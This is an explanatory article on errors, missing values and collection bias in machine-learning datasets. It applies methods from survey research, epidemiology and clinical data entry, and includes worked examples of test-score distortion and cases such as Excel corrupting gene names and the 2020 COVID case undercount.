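# Errors and missing entries in machine-learning datasets: methods from social science and biomedicine

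## How wrong values and missing values differ from biased collection

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a computer model. Most datasets of any size contain some wrong values and lack some values they should have. Survey researchers, psychologists who design tests, epidemiologists and the organisers of clinical trials have always worked with imperfect records of people, and have developed methods for preventing errors, estimating how many remain, correcting results for them and reporting the rest. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, traces statistical work on incomplete data back to the 1930s. Whether such a method helps with an AI dataset depends first on what is wrong with the data. Correcting wrong values does not fill in missing ones, and neither repair helps when the dataset holds the wrong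 mix of cases.

In the most common kind of machine learning, each example has features and a label. The features are the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the wording of a question. The label is the answer or category attached to the example, such as "cat" or the correct option in a multiple-choice test. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, assigns the label. *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (2019), a paper from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a system that predicts when an unemployed person will find work. Its features are the person's demographic details and employment history, and its label is whether the person had found a job after some time.

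Developers normally split their examples into a training set, used to fit the model, and an evaluation set, held back to test it. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, explain that fresh examples give a valid estimate of the model's performance on new cases, whereas its error rate on the training examples is too low because it has partly fitted their random quirks.

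Faults in the training set change what a model learns, while faults in the evaluation set distort its measured performance, even if the model is good. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) measures the second effect using a benchmark for data extracted from scientific papers, where 15% of the benchmark's records were wrong. Against correct test values, a model trained on the raw data had an average error of 0.175 decades (a decade is a factor of ten), and a model trained on cleaned data had an average error of 0.136. Against uncleaned test values, the same models' measured errors were 0.319 and 0.269. The wrong test records nearly doubled the measured error of both models and lowered the apparent reduction in error from cleaning the training data from 22% to 16%.

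A wrong value differs from the true value it should record. This difference is called measurement error, or misclassification when the value is a category, as when a wolf is labelled "dog". A value is missing when an example is in the dataset but its label or one of its features is blank. Collection bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the cases it should represent. A speech recogniser trained mainly on men's voices, to take FRA's example, may do badly on women's voices even if every recording is clear and every transcript is correct.

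A formula for census records makes the separation between absent cases and wrong values exact. In *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026), *I* equals 1 if the census captures a person and 0 if it does not, and *D* equals 1 if the census places that person in the wrong area. The error for each person is then

*E* = (1 − *I*) + *I* × *D*.

The term (1 − *I*) covers people the census missed, and *I* × *D* covers people it counted but put in the wrong place. Only a counted person can have a wrong address, so the two terms don't overlap.

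### Total survey error

Survey researchers keep track of these faults with a framework called total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, trace it to the early days of sample surveys, when statisticians wanted to describe how real fieldwork departs from the ideal conditions under which a random sample gives unbiased estimates. They concede that most surveys never measure all the components of error, because the designs for doing so are burdensome. They consider the framework most useful for balancing costs against errors when planning a survey.

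The framework's measurement side concerns values and covers the steps from a concept, such as political leaning, to an entry in a file. Its representation side concerns cases and covers the steps from a population to the people in the file. The definitions below come from *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), which adapted the framework to social media data.

| Side | Component | What goes wrong | Example in an AI dataset |
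|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Validity | The chosen indicator does not capture the concept | Nationality stands in for country of origin |
| Measurement | Measurement error (narrow sense) | The respondent cannot or will not give the true answer | An annotator picks the wrong label |
| Measurement | Processing error | Coding, cleaning or conversion alters a value | A parser drops a minus sign |
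| Representation | Coverage error | The list from which researchers sample omits part of the population, or includes cases that do not belong | Web data omit people who are offline |
| Representation | Sampling error | The sample differs from the list | A 1,000-question test differs from the pool of possible questions |
| Representation | Nonresponse error | Selected people do not take part | Users opt out of sharing their data |

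Sen and colleagues also list adjustment error, which arises when researchers reweight a sample to make up for other faults. Survey researchers use "measurement error" both for all errors on the measurement side and for the specific error that arises when a respondent answers. Sen and colleagues call the latter "response error" to avoid confusion.

Validity is easy to confuse with accuracy. FRA's example is using nationality as a proxy for country of origin. A dataset could record everyone's nationality correctly and still be wrong about where some people came from, because they have changed citizenship. Checking the entries against passports would find no errors.

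Data processing can add substantial error. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, cite figures on occupation coding, in which specialists assign a respondent's job description to a standard category. Experts from different institutes chose the same category 57% of the time. Two experts from the same institute agreed about 71% of the time at one institute and 84% at another. Some of the disagreement therefore came from differences in the institutes' coding practices, and a model trained on one institute's codes would learn that institute's practices.

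FRA's 2018 figures give a sense of how many people a dataset can fail to represent. That year, 11% of people in the EU said they never used the internet, rising to 27% among those aged 55 to 74, and 56% took part in social networks. A dataset built from social media posts therefore left out almost half the population before any sampling.

### Information bias and selection bias

Epidemiologists use other names for much the same problems. Information bias comes from wrong information about the people in a study, and selection bias comes from how people got into it. *Monitoring vaccination coverage* illustrates both with surveys that estimate the share of children vaccinated. Selection bias occurs when the sampling list leaves out homeless families, or when an interviewer swaps a sampled household for one easier to reach. Vaccination teams tend to miss the same families, so the estimate is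 usually too high. Information bias occurs when the vaccination record is wrong, a clerk copies it incorrectly, or a parent misremembers. These errors can make the estimate too high or too low.

Information bias therefore corresponds roughly to the measurement side of total survey error, and selection bias to the representation side. *Surveys in clinical research* groups coverage error, biased sampling and nonresponse as selection bias and treats measurement error separately. The match is rough because total survey error includes random variation, while epidemiologists reserve the word "bias" for systematic error. An unlucky random sample has sampling error but no selection bias. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on vaccination surveys, classifies sampling error as random and a faulty sampling list as selection bias. Epidemiologists also worry about confounding, in which some other factor distorts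 the apparent effect of an exposure on a disease, but total survey error has no category for it.

Björk, Nilsson and colleagues (2020), in *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research*, found that "selection bias" has no consistent definition across disciplines, and that existing definitions confuse the mechanism of selection with its consequences.

### Random and systematic error

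Random error varies from one measurement to the next, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Systematic error, or bias, leans the same way each time. Hansen, Benson and colleagues (2016), in *Survey Quality*, combine the two in the mean squared error of an estimate:

mean squared error = variance + bias².

They add that survey organisations do not typically calculate it for each statistic. The true value needed to compute the bias is often unknown, and the benchmark used in its place may also be inaccurate.

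Annotators make both kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the error of annotator *i* on item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

ε*ᵢⱼₜ* = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*.

Here β*ⱼ* is the difficulty of the item. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk, so even careful annotators may label it wrongly. The term ρ*ᵢ* is the annotator's stable tendency, as when someone without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false on both a first and a second try. The term σ*ᵢⱼₜ* is a passing lapse, as when one person accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth on one occasion and rejects it on another. Only the lapse is random, so having the same person label everything twice would expose it but leave the vitamin D mistake in place.

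All of this assumes that a true label exists. For hate speech and other matters of judgement, Chew and colleagues allow that each annotator may have their own true label, in which case some disagreement is not error.

### Why values go missing

The standard classification of missing data, which dates to the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work, is based on what determines the gaps. Here, *M* is the pattern of gaps, *X*obs is the values in the dataset, and *X*mis is the values that would have filled the gaps. The definitions and most of the examples here follow Fan.

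Data are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** when *P*(*M* | *X*obs, *X*mis) = *P*(*M*), meaning that the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any values, observed or missing. For example, if a questionnaire is too long for anyone to finish, researchers can give each respondent a random subset of the questions, and the answers to the omitted questions are then MCAR.

Data are **missing at random (MAR)** when the chance that a value is missing may depend on the observed data but, given those data, not on the missing values: *P*(*M* | *X*obs, *X*mis) = *P*(*M* | *X*obs). Suppose men in a survey withhold their weight more often than women, but heavy men do so no more often than light men. Whether weight is missing then depends on sex, which the survey records.

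Data are **missing not at random (MNAR)** when the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved values even after accounting for the observed data, or *P*(*M* | *X*obs, *X*mis) ≠ *P*(*M* | *X*obs). This happens, for example, when people with high incomes refuse to state them.

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because such gaps can follow a strong pattern. Analysts generally cannot tell from the recorded data whether gaps are MAR or missing not at random (MNAR), because they would need the missing values to check. They therefore have to assume a mechanism before they fill the gaps with estimates (imputation), and the assumption can be wrong.

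### One test, three faults

Suppose half of the target questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Its true accuracy on the target questions is then 80%, and it would also score 80% on a perfect 1,000-question test with the same mix.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 answer keys (5%) are wrong at random, and that the model never gives the wrong answer listed in a bad key. The model loses credit for the 40 of those questions it answered correctly, and still gets none for the 10 it got wrong. Its score is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%.

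Epidemiologists would describe the faulty key as an imperfect diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it classifies correctly. With "positive" meaning a right answer, the 1,000 answers fall into four cells:

| | Truly right | Truly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked right** | 760 (true positives) | 0 (false positives) |
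| **Marked wrong** | 40 (false negatives) | 200 (true negatives) |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 760/800 = 95%, and specificity is 200/200 = 100%. For a model grader (a language model that scores other models' answers), both figures would usually be below 100%, and testers can use them to correct a score.

Wrong values also distort comparisons between models. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification non-differential when it affects the compared groups equally often, and notes that it then tends, with some exceptions, to shrink the measured effect. A weaker model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 66.5% on the same faulty key, narrowing the gap between the two models from 10 points to 9.5. Differential misclassification, which affects the groups unequally,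 is less predictable. For example, a grader that mostly misjudged one model's style of answer could widen the gap or reverse it.

Now suppose every key is right but 100 answers are missing, 80 of which would have been wrong. The remaining 900 answers include 780 right ones, so the score is 86.7%.

*Biased collection.* Suppose every key is right and every answer is present, but 800 of the questions are easy and 200 are hard. The model gets 760 easy questions and 130 hard ones right, so it scores 89%.

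There are three possible repairs. Re-keying means checking the answer keys and correcting the bad ones. Bounding means computing the score twice, once with every missing answer counted as wrong and once with every one counted as right. Reweighting means making easy and hard questions each count for half of the total. The table shows the result of applying each repair to each fault, assuming that all 100 missing answers belong to hard questions.

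| Fault | Reported score | After re-keying | After bounding | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of keys wrong | 76% | **80%** | 76% | 76% |
| 100 answers missing | 86.7% | 86.7% | **78% to 88%** | 85.6% |
| Too many easy questions | 89% | 89% | 89% | **80%** |

Each repair addresses only its own fault. Bounding gives a range that contains the true score, whatever the missing answers would have been. A tester who wants a single figure has to model the missing answers. For example, if the tester reran 25 of the 100 lost questions, chosen at random, and got 5 right answers, they could estimate that 20 of the 100 would have been right, which brings the score back to 80%.

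In the missing-answers case, reweighting lowers the score only slightly, from 86.7% to 85.6%. It restores the share of hard questions, but the remaining answers to those questions are more often correct than the missing ones. If the missing answers had been typical of hard questions, with 35 of the 100 wrong, reweighting would have returned exactly 80%, and the answers would have been missing at random (MAR) given question difficulty. Because 80 of them were wrong, they are missing not at random (MNAR).

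Faults can also offset each other. If 80% of the questions are easy and 10% of the answer keys are wrong, the score is 0.89 × 0.90, or 80.1%, which is almost exactly right. Correcting only the keys would then raise the score to 89%.

### Why more data reduces random error only

If the test has 100 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 76% runs from about 68% to 84%, which includes the true accuracy of 80%. With 10,000 questions and the same share of wrong keys, the interval narrows to about 75.2% to 76.8% and excludes the true accuracy. In Hansen and colleagues' formula, the extra questions cut the variance from about 18 squared percentage points to 0.2, while the squared bias stays at 16. The EFSA guidance defines systematic error as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

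The bad keys in this example were wrong at random, and they still lowered the score in one direction. Random errors in numbers can cancel. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours once and four hours the next time, and the average is right. Categories leave less room for this, because an error on a right answer can only turn it into a wrong one. Gruber and colleagues prove the point for training labels. Let *Z* be the true label, *Y* the recorded one and *x* the features:

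*P*(*Y*=1 | *x*) = *P*(*Z*=1 | *x*) + *P*(*Y*=1, *Z*=0 | *x*) − *P*(*Y*=0, *Z*=1 | *x*).

A model trained on the recorded labels *Y* learns the true probability of a positive, plus the rate of false positives, minus the rate of false negatives. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, cases that are truly positive 90% of the time are labeled positive only 82% of the time. This distortion is zero only where positives and negatives are equally common, and adding more examples with the same flaw does not remove it.

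Numerical errors cancel only when values are averaged. Researchers who search a materials database for extreme properties tend to select the records with the largest errors. In the benchmark from *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest reported values when 15% of all records were wrong, and 39% when 5% were.

Additional data also has to be of the right kind to reduce error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends total survey error to tests of language models under the name "total evaluation error". The variance of an average score includes separate terms that shrink with the number of test items, the number of prompt wordings, and the number of model graders. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the interaction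 between grader and item for another 16.7%, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Adding items does not reduce the error from the choice of grader. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of model answers, ordinary confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items grew.

### Where the categories overlap

A missing value can turn into collection bias during cleaning. Most standard software drops every record with a gap, a practice known as complete-case analysis. Let *R* equal 1 for a complete record. Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained on complete records learns

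*f*(*y* | *x*, *R*=1) = [*P*(*R*=1 | *y*, *x*) / *P*(*R*=1 | *x*)] × *f*(*y* | *x*).

The fraction in brackets equals 1 only if, among cases with the same features, the chance of a complete record does not depend on the label. This condition holds when data are MCAR but may not when they are MAR, so MAR alone does not make it safe to drop incomplete records. If high earners withhold their incomes and the analyst deletes their rows, the dataset is left with people on lower incomes, and the next user cannot tell from any gaps that records were removed.

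An analyst who merges two sources faces the same choice. Keeping only the people who appear in both drops the others from the dataset, while keeping everyone leaves gaps wherever a source has no record of a person. Specialists do not fully agree on how to classify such gaps. Gruber and colleagues put unanswered questions mostly on the measurement side of total survey error, while *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* puts them under representation, together with people who never took part.

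A missing value becomes a wrong value when someone fills it in with a number that looks real. Fan describes this problem in measurements of gene activity in single cells. The instruments often fail to detect an active gene, and the data then show a zero, which is also the correct entry for an inactive gene. Neither a search for blank entries nor a check for implausible values catches these errors, since zero is a plausible value.

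Some researchers no longer treat wrong values and missing values as separate kinds of fault. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool that inserts errors into tables and then repairs them, uses a generalisation of Rubin's scheme in which errors can occur completely at random, at random or not at random, and a missing value is one type of error. This suits the study of how errors arise, but the distinction still matters for repair, because a blank cell shows where the problem is, whereas a wrong value must first be detected.

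During cleaning, an analyst who deletes a suspicious value turns a measurement error into a missing value, and one who deletes the whole row may turn it into collection bias. A reviewer who sees only the cleaned file may not be able to tell which fault the data originally had, so it is worth asking for the raw file and a record of the deletions.

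## Preventing errors in labelling, data entry and processing

A record in a dataset usually starts as an answer on an annotator's screen, a paper form or an entry in a medical chart. Someone types, scans or copies it into a file, which software then converts, filters and merges with others. Errors can enter at every step, and a safeguard at one step rarely helps with another. For example, two typists who copy a form independently will both reproduce a tick that the respondent put in the wrong box.

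### Wording the question

Survey researchers have studied for decades why people give wrong answers to questions that look clear. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply the findings to labelling. They start from a standard model in which a respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement and fits the judgement to the available options. An annotator who has to mark comments as "toxic" may understand the word differently from the person who wrote the instructions. Another may think a comment is mildly rude but have to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic".

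Answering survey questions takes effort, and many respondents settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies found that people do not read every option in a select-all-that-apply list. Respondents also tend to skip instructions, and they seldom click on a definition if they believe they know the term. Some say yes to any yes/no question. Others notice that a "yes" brings up further questions and start answering "no", which is called motivated misreporting.

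Small changes of wording also affect answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example that asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television produces different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts.

Eckman and colleagues recommend writing survey questions at an eighth-grade reading level or lower (roughly age 13 to 14) and putting any definition in the question itself, not behind a link. Examples in the instructions should include unusual cases, because respondents who see only common ones tend to leave out unusual ones. Survey organisations also test their questions before fieldwork. In cognitive interviewing, test respondents explain what they took each question to mean, and a small pilot then shows how long people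 take and how often they answer "don't know". Eckman and colleagues suspect that plainer wording would also improve labels, but they knew of no research testing reading level or ambiguous terms in labelling instructions.

Offering annotators a "don't know" option seems to do little harm, and it helps dataset builders find where the labels are weak. Some survey researchers worry that the option gives people an easy way out. In one labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, half the annotators had the option, fewer than 3% of them used it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators marked more items as "uncertain" in some kinds of text than in others, and the trained model also did worse on the kinds with more uncertain items.

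### One task in five layouts

Kern and colleagues tested directly whether the layout of a labelling task changes the labels. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States through the platform Prolific to label 3,000 tweets from an existing collection for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts and gave all annotators the same definitions. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received labels from three people in each layout.

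The researchers then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model common in text classification at the time. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and tested on the other 750, repeating this ten times. The last two columns of the table give balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), measured against test labels from all five layouts together.

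| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
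| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Annotators using layout D found a quarter more hate speech in the same tweets than those using layout A. Layout A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators using layout A may have ticked one box and moved on, or they may have thought too hard about the difference between the two categories when they saw them side by side. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not test layout A with the boxes in the opposite order.

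Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels that individual tweets received in different layouts, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Part of this disagreement must come from using different annotators for each layout, since a majority of three votes is noisy. A second group of annotators on the same layout would have shown how large that part was.

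The effects on the trained models were smaller, at most three points of balanced accuracy. Eckman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that separate screens give better training data than a single screen. Layout B beat layout A on both measures in the table, and on a further measure for offensive language, but it was marginally worse on that measure for hate speech. There are also no true labels to check the layouts against, so a higher rate of hate speech is not necessarily more accurate. Kern and colleagues conclude that none of the five layouts is clearly best. They suggest using several in the same project, so that the quirks of one do not affect the whole dataset, and recording which was used for each label.

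### Order, fatigue and pay

An annotator's answer can also depend on the preceding items. A very hateful post can make the next one seem milder (a contrast effect) or more hateful (an assimilation effect). Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether successive labels were correlated in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that after giving one label, annotators could be more or less likely to give it again, and that a poor item could raise or lower the rating of the next.

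The order of the questions affects the labels, as does the order of the items. In an experiment that preceded the five-layout study, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they answered the hate-speech question first, and 39.3% when they answered the offensive-language question first.

Fatigue probably causes some order effects. Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire goes on, and Eckman and colleagues report an experiment in which annotators flagged fewer tweets later in the task. Layouts D and E fit this pattern, since each category received fewer labels when it came second. None of these experiments separated fatigue from other possible causes, such as annotators becoming stricter about what counts as hateful after seeing many examples.

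The standard safeguard against order effects is to show each annotator the items in a different random order. This keeps an item from always following the same neighbour, so order effects cause random rather than systematic errors in its label. If everyone flags less after the thirtieth item, however, the whole dataset will still contain too few flags, and shorter sessions are a better remedy. Random order is also incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item to label based on which is expected to improve the model most.

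Dataset builders should save the position of each item and the time spent on it. Survey researchers call such data paradata and use them to find careless respondents. Some surveys also show a message to people who click through too quickly, and in one study the message slowed them down without making more of them quit. Labelling projects often insert test items with known answers, which can expose annotators who have misunderstood the task as well as those who are not trying.

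Evidence is mixed on whether paying labellers for accuracy gets more effort from them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite one study in which performance pay helped and two in which it made no difference. Higher fixed pay has not consistently improved labels either.

### Checking a model's suggested label

Many projects now show annotators a label suggested by a model and ask them to accept or correct it, which is faster than labelling from scratch. Survey organisations have long used a similar practice, called dependent verification, in which a second coder sees the first coder's work and checks it. In both cases, the checker may trust the label they are shown too much.

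Beck and colleagues tested this on 2,784 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written these values by hand to control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

The experiment varied three things at random:

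- Half the annotators had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the annotators could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven suggestions were wrong.

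Having to enter the correct value made annotators reject fewer suggestions. They let more wrong values through, as research on motivated misreporting would predict, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for annotators' characteristics and time on the task. The net effect in another project would depend on the quality of the suggestions. When nearly all suggestions are correct, most errors are false rejections, so the requirement might improve accuracy. The remaining errors would still be harder to find, because they would all match the model's errors.

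Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. According to Beck and colleagues, the bonus may have had little effect because the annotators were already trying their best, the sum was too small, or a place in the top 10% seemed out of reach.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Annotators who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This result is less secure than the others because attitudes cannot be assigned at random and only 1,230 of the annotators had completed the attitude survey a week earlier. Still, it is a reason for caution about having AI developers check their own model's labels, since Beck and colleagues expect developers to be unusually favourable to AI.

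Detection depended most on the kind of error. Annotators caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the definitions to spot. Only 21% accepted a correct suggestion that they could tell was right only if they knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Human review of this kind guards reasonably well against slips but poorly against a model's misreading of the rules.

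Because every group saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether suggestions made the labels better or worse. A dataset builder can find out by having annotators label a random subset from scratch. Measuring agreement between annotators cannot replace this test, because people who see the same wrong suggestion may all accept it. Beck and colleagues also propose, but did not test, having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. The first group would then save no effort by accepting a wrong suggestion.

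### Typing, scanning and copying from records

Much data still starts on paper or in a document that someone has to turn into a table. Clinical trials have measured the errors in this step more thoroughly than most fields. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results for four methods:

- **Record abstraction** means reading a patient's medical record and picking out the values that the study needs.
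- **Optical scanning** means using software to read marks or characters from a form.
- **Single entry** means that one person types the form into a database.
- **Double entry** means that two people type the same form independently, and a third person, the adjudicator, resolves any differences.

The last column of the table applies each pooled rate to a study with 50,000 values, such as 1,000 patients with 50 values each.

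| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range per 10,000 values | Expected errors in 50,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 70 to 2,784 | 3,285 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 2 to 358 | 370 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 4 to 650 | 145 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 4 to 33 | 70 |

In this example, double entry would prevent 75 of the errors left by single entry, far fewer than the 3,285 that come from abstraction, which requires people to find and interpret information as well as copy it. AI developers do similar work when they collect benchmark questions from textbooks or measurements from scientific papers. If the clinical figures apply to that work, having two people extract the values independently should prevent more errors than having two people type them.

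Double entry works because two typists rarely make the same mistake. If each mistyped 0.29% of values independently, both would be wrong on the same value about once in 119,000. The pooled error rate for double entry is far higher, at about 1 in 700. Adjudicators' mistakes, handwriting that misled both typists, and differences between the studies may each explain part of the gap.

There are reasons for some caution about these figures. The papers date from 1978 to 2008, before most trials moved to web-based data collection. Only eight of the 93 that met the inclusion criteria had a comparison group. The studies also counted errors in different ways, and Garza and colleagues note that counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. They also think studies with low error rates were more likely to report them.

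*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) supports ranking double entry above single entry. It compared single entry, double entry and automated scanning on the same 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. In about 21,600 tick-box fields, single entry produced eight errors, while double entry and scanning produced one each. In 297 handwritten number fields, scanning made three errors, single entry two and double entry one, which is a higher error rate than for tick boxes but too few errors to rank the methods. People had to help the scanning software with 20% of the handwritten answers, compared with at most about 2% on any of the tick-box questionnaires. Paulsen and colleagues checked the paper originals only when the three methods disagreed, so they would have missed any error common to all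 three.

Checking against the source is the only way to find errors that every later copy shares. A reviewer draws a random sample of values from the finished file, compares each one with the original record and counts the differences. Comparing a database with the paper form reveals typing errors. Someone has to go back to the medical record to find abstraction errors, and repeat the test or interview to find errors in the record itself.

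### Range checks, consistency checks and the fewest changes

Software can catch some errors as people type. A range check rejects impossible values, such as an age of 212. A consistency check compares fields, and might reject a discharge date that falls before the admission date. Garza and colleagues expect trials to rely more on such checks as data collection moves online. They think the checks are probably more effective than visual inspection, since studies in other fields found that human inspectors had error rates of 16% to 30%. But people ignore warnings when they see too many, and a range check will miss an age of 47 typed as 74.

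A consistency check can show that a record contains an error without showing where it is. If a census record describes a six-year-old as the unmarried spouse of the head of the household, the age, the marital status or the relationship could be wrong. In 1976 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Tim Holt proposed changing as few fields as possible to make such a record pass every check.

Suppose the census office has written two checks, each of which forbids a combination of values:

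1. A person under 15 cannot be married.
2. An unmarried person cannot be the spouse of the head.

The record fails only the second check. Changing the marital status to "married" would fix that but break the first check. Fellegi and Holt's method avoids this trap by first working out every check that the written ones imply. A person under 15 must be unmarried, and an unmarried person cannot be a spouse, so there is a third check:

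3. A person under 15 cannot be the spouse of the head.

The record fails checks 2 and 3. Let *F*ᵣ be the set of fields that check *r* involves. The method looks for the smallest set of fields *S* that contains at least one field from every failed check:

*S* ∩ *F*ᵣ ≠ ∅ for every failed check *r*.

Check 2 involves marital status and relationship, and check 3 involves age and relationship, so changing relationship alone is enough. For example, the child could become the head's son or daughter. Fellegi and Holt proved that once the list of implied checks is complete, the fields in *S* can always be filled in so that the record satisfies every check. The list can become very long when a record has many fields.

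The rule assumes that errors are rare and occur independently, so one error is a more likely explanation than two. Where some fields are more reliable than others, an agency can weight each field by its reliability and minimise the total weight of the fields it changes. The resulting record is consistent but may still be inaccurate.

The fewest-changes rule assumes that errors in different fields arise separately, but automated pipelines can easily break this assumption. For example, an evaluation log might mark a response as a refusal but also record that the model chose option C and scored 1. Under the checks, a refusal cannot have a chosen option or a score of 1. The rule would therefore relabel the refusal as an answer, which is right if the refusal flag was set by mistake. But if a script picked a stray letter C out of a real refusal and then scored it, one fault produced two wrong fields,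 and the rule would change the only correct one. Where the raw response still exists, someone should read it before changing any of the fields.

### When spreadsheets change or drop data

Software can alter carefully entered values. The best-documented example comes from genetics, where Microsoft Excel reads gene names such as SEPT1 and MARCH1 as dates and converts them without a warning. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reported a search of Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names.

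The finding received wide attention in 2016, but the errors continued. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) screened papers from 2014 to 2020 and confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists (30.9%). The yearly figure stayed between 28% and 33%. The rate was higher than in the earlier study, but the new search covered many more journals and also looked for five-digit numbers, which appear when someone reformats a converted date as a number. These numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a subset that the researchers examined. The increase therefore does not mean that the problem grew.

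The body that names human genes has since changed the most vulnerable names, so that SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. This solves only part of the problem. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms, and a computer's language settings create others. For example, AGO2 can become 2 August on a computer set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese.

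Excel's conversion of gene names to dates cannot always be reversed. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, found date errors in 28 of 81 gene files published in June 2022. The tool corrected most of them but failed on files where "Mar-01" had no other identifier beside it, because both MARC1 and MARCH1 turn into that date. Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend using scripts and plain text files instead of spreadsheets. Anyone who has to use Excel should set the column type to text before importing the data and sort the gene column afterwards, which brings any dates and numbers to the top.

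A spreadsheet can also lose whole records. In October 2020, Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* disclosed that the daily figures had left out 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October. The agency said that some files of positive results had exceeded the maximum size, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. A BBC article archived by News Sniffer traced the loss to Excel. MobyGeek's *16,000 COVID-19 Cases Were Missing Because The UK Used Microsoft Excel* adds that the agency used the old XLS format, which holds about 65,000 rows. Each case took up many rows, so a file could hold only about 1,400 cases.

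A limit of this kind does the most damage when numbers are rising, because the files fill up and the newest cases are left out. Most of the missing cases were from the last few days of the period. After the agency restored them, the BBC found that the count of reported cases in the North West of England for the week to 1 October rose by 92.6%, although a few of the added results had arrived later. The omission also delayed contact tracing. Digital Health (2020) reported that tracers had received all the outstanding cases by 1 a.m. on 3 October, about a week after the first of them.

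The agency then added the missing cases to the totals for 3 and 4 October, and the government had to warn on its dashboard that those two days were artificially high. A forecasting model trained on cases by publication date would have been fitted to a false dip followed by a false jump. Training it on cases by test date would have avoided both.

### Comparable faults in AI pipelines

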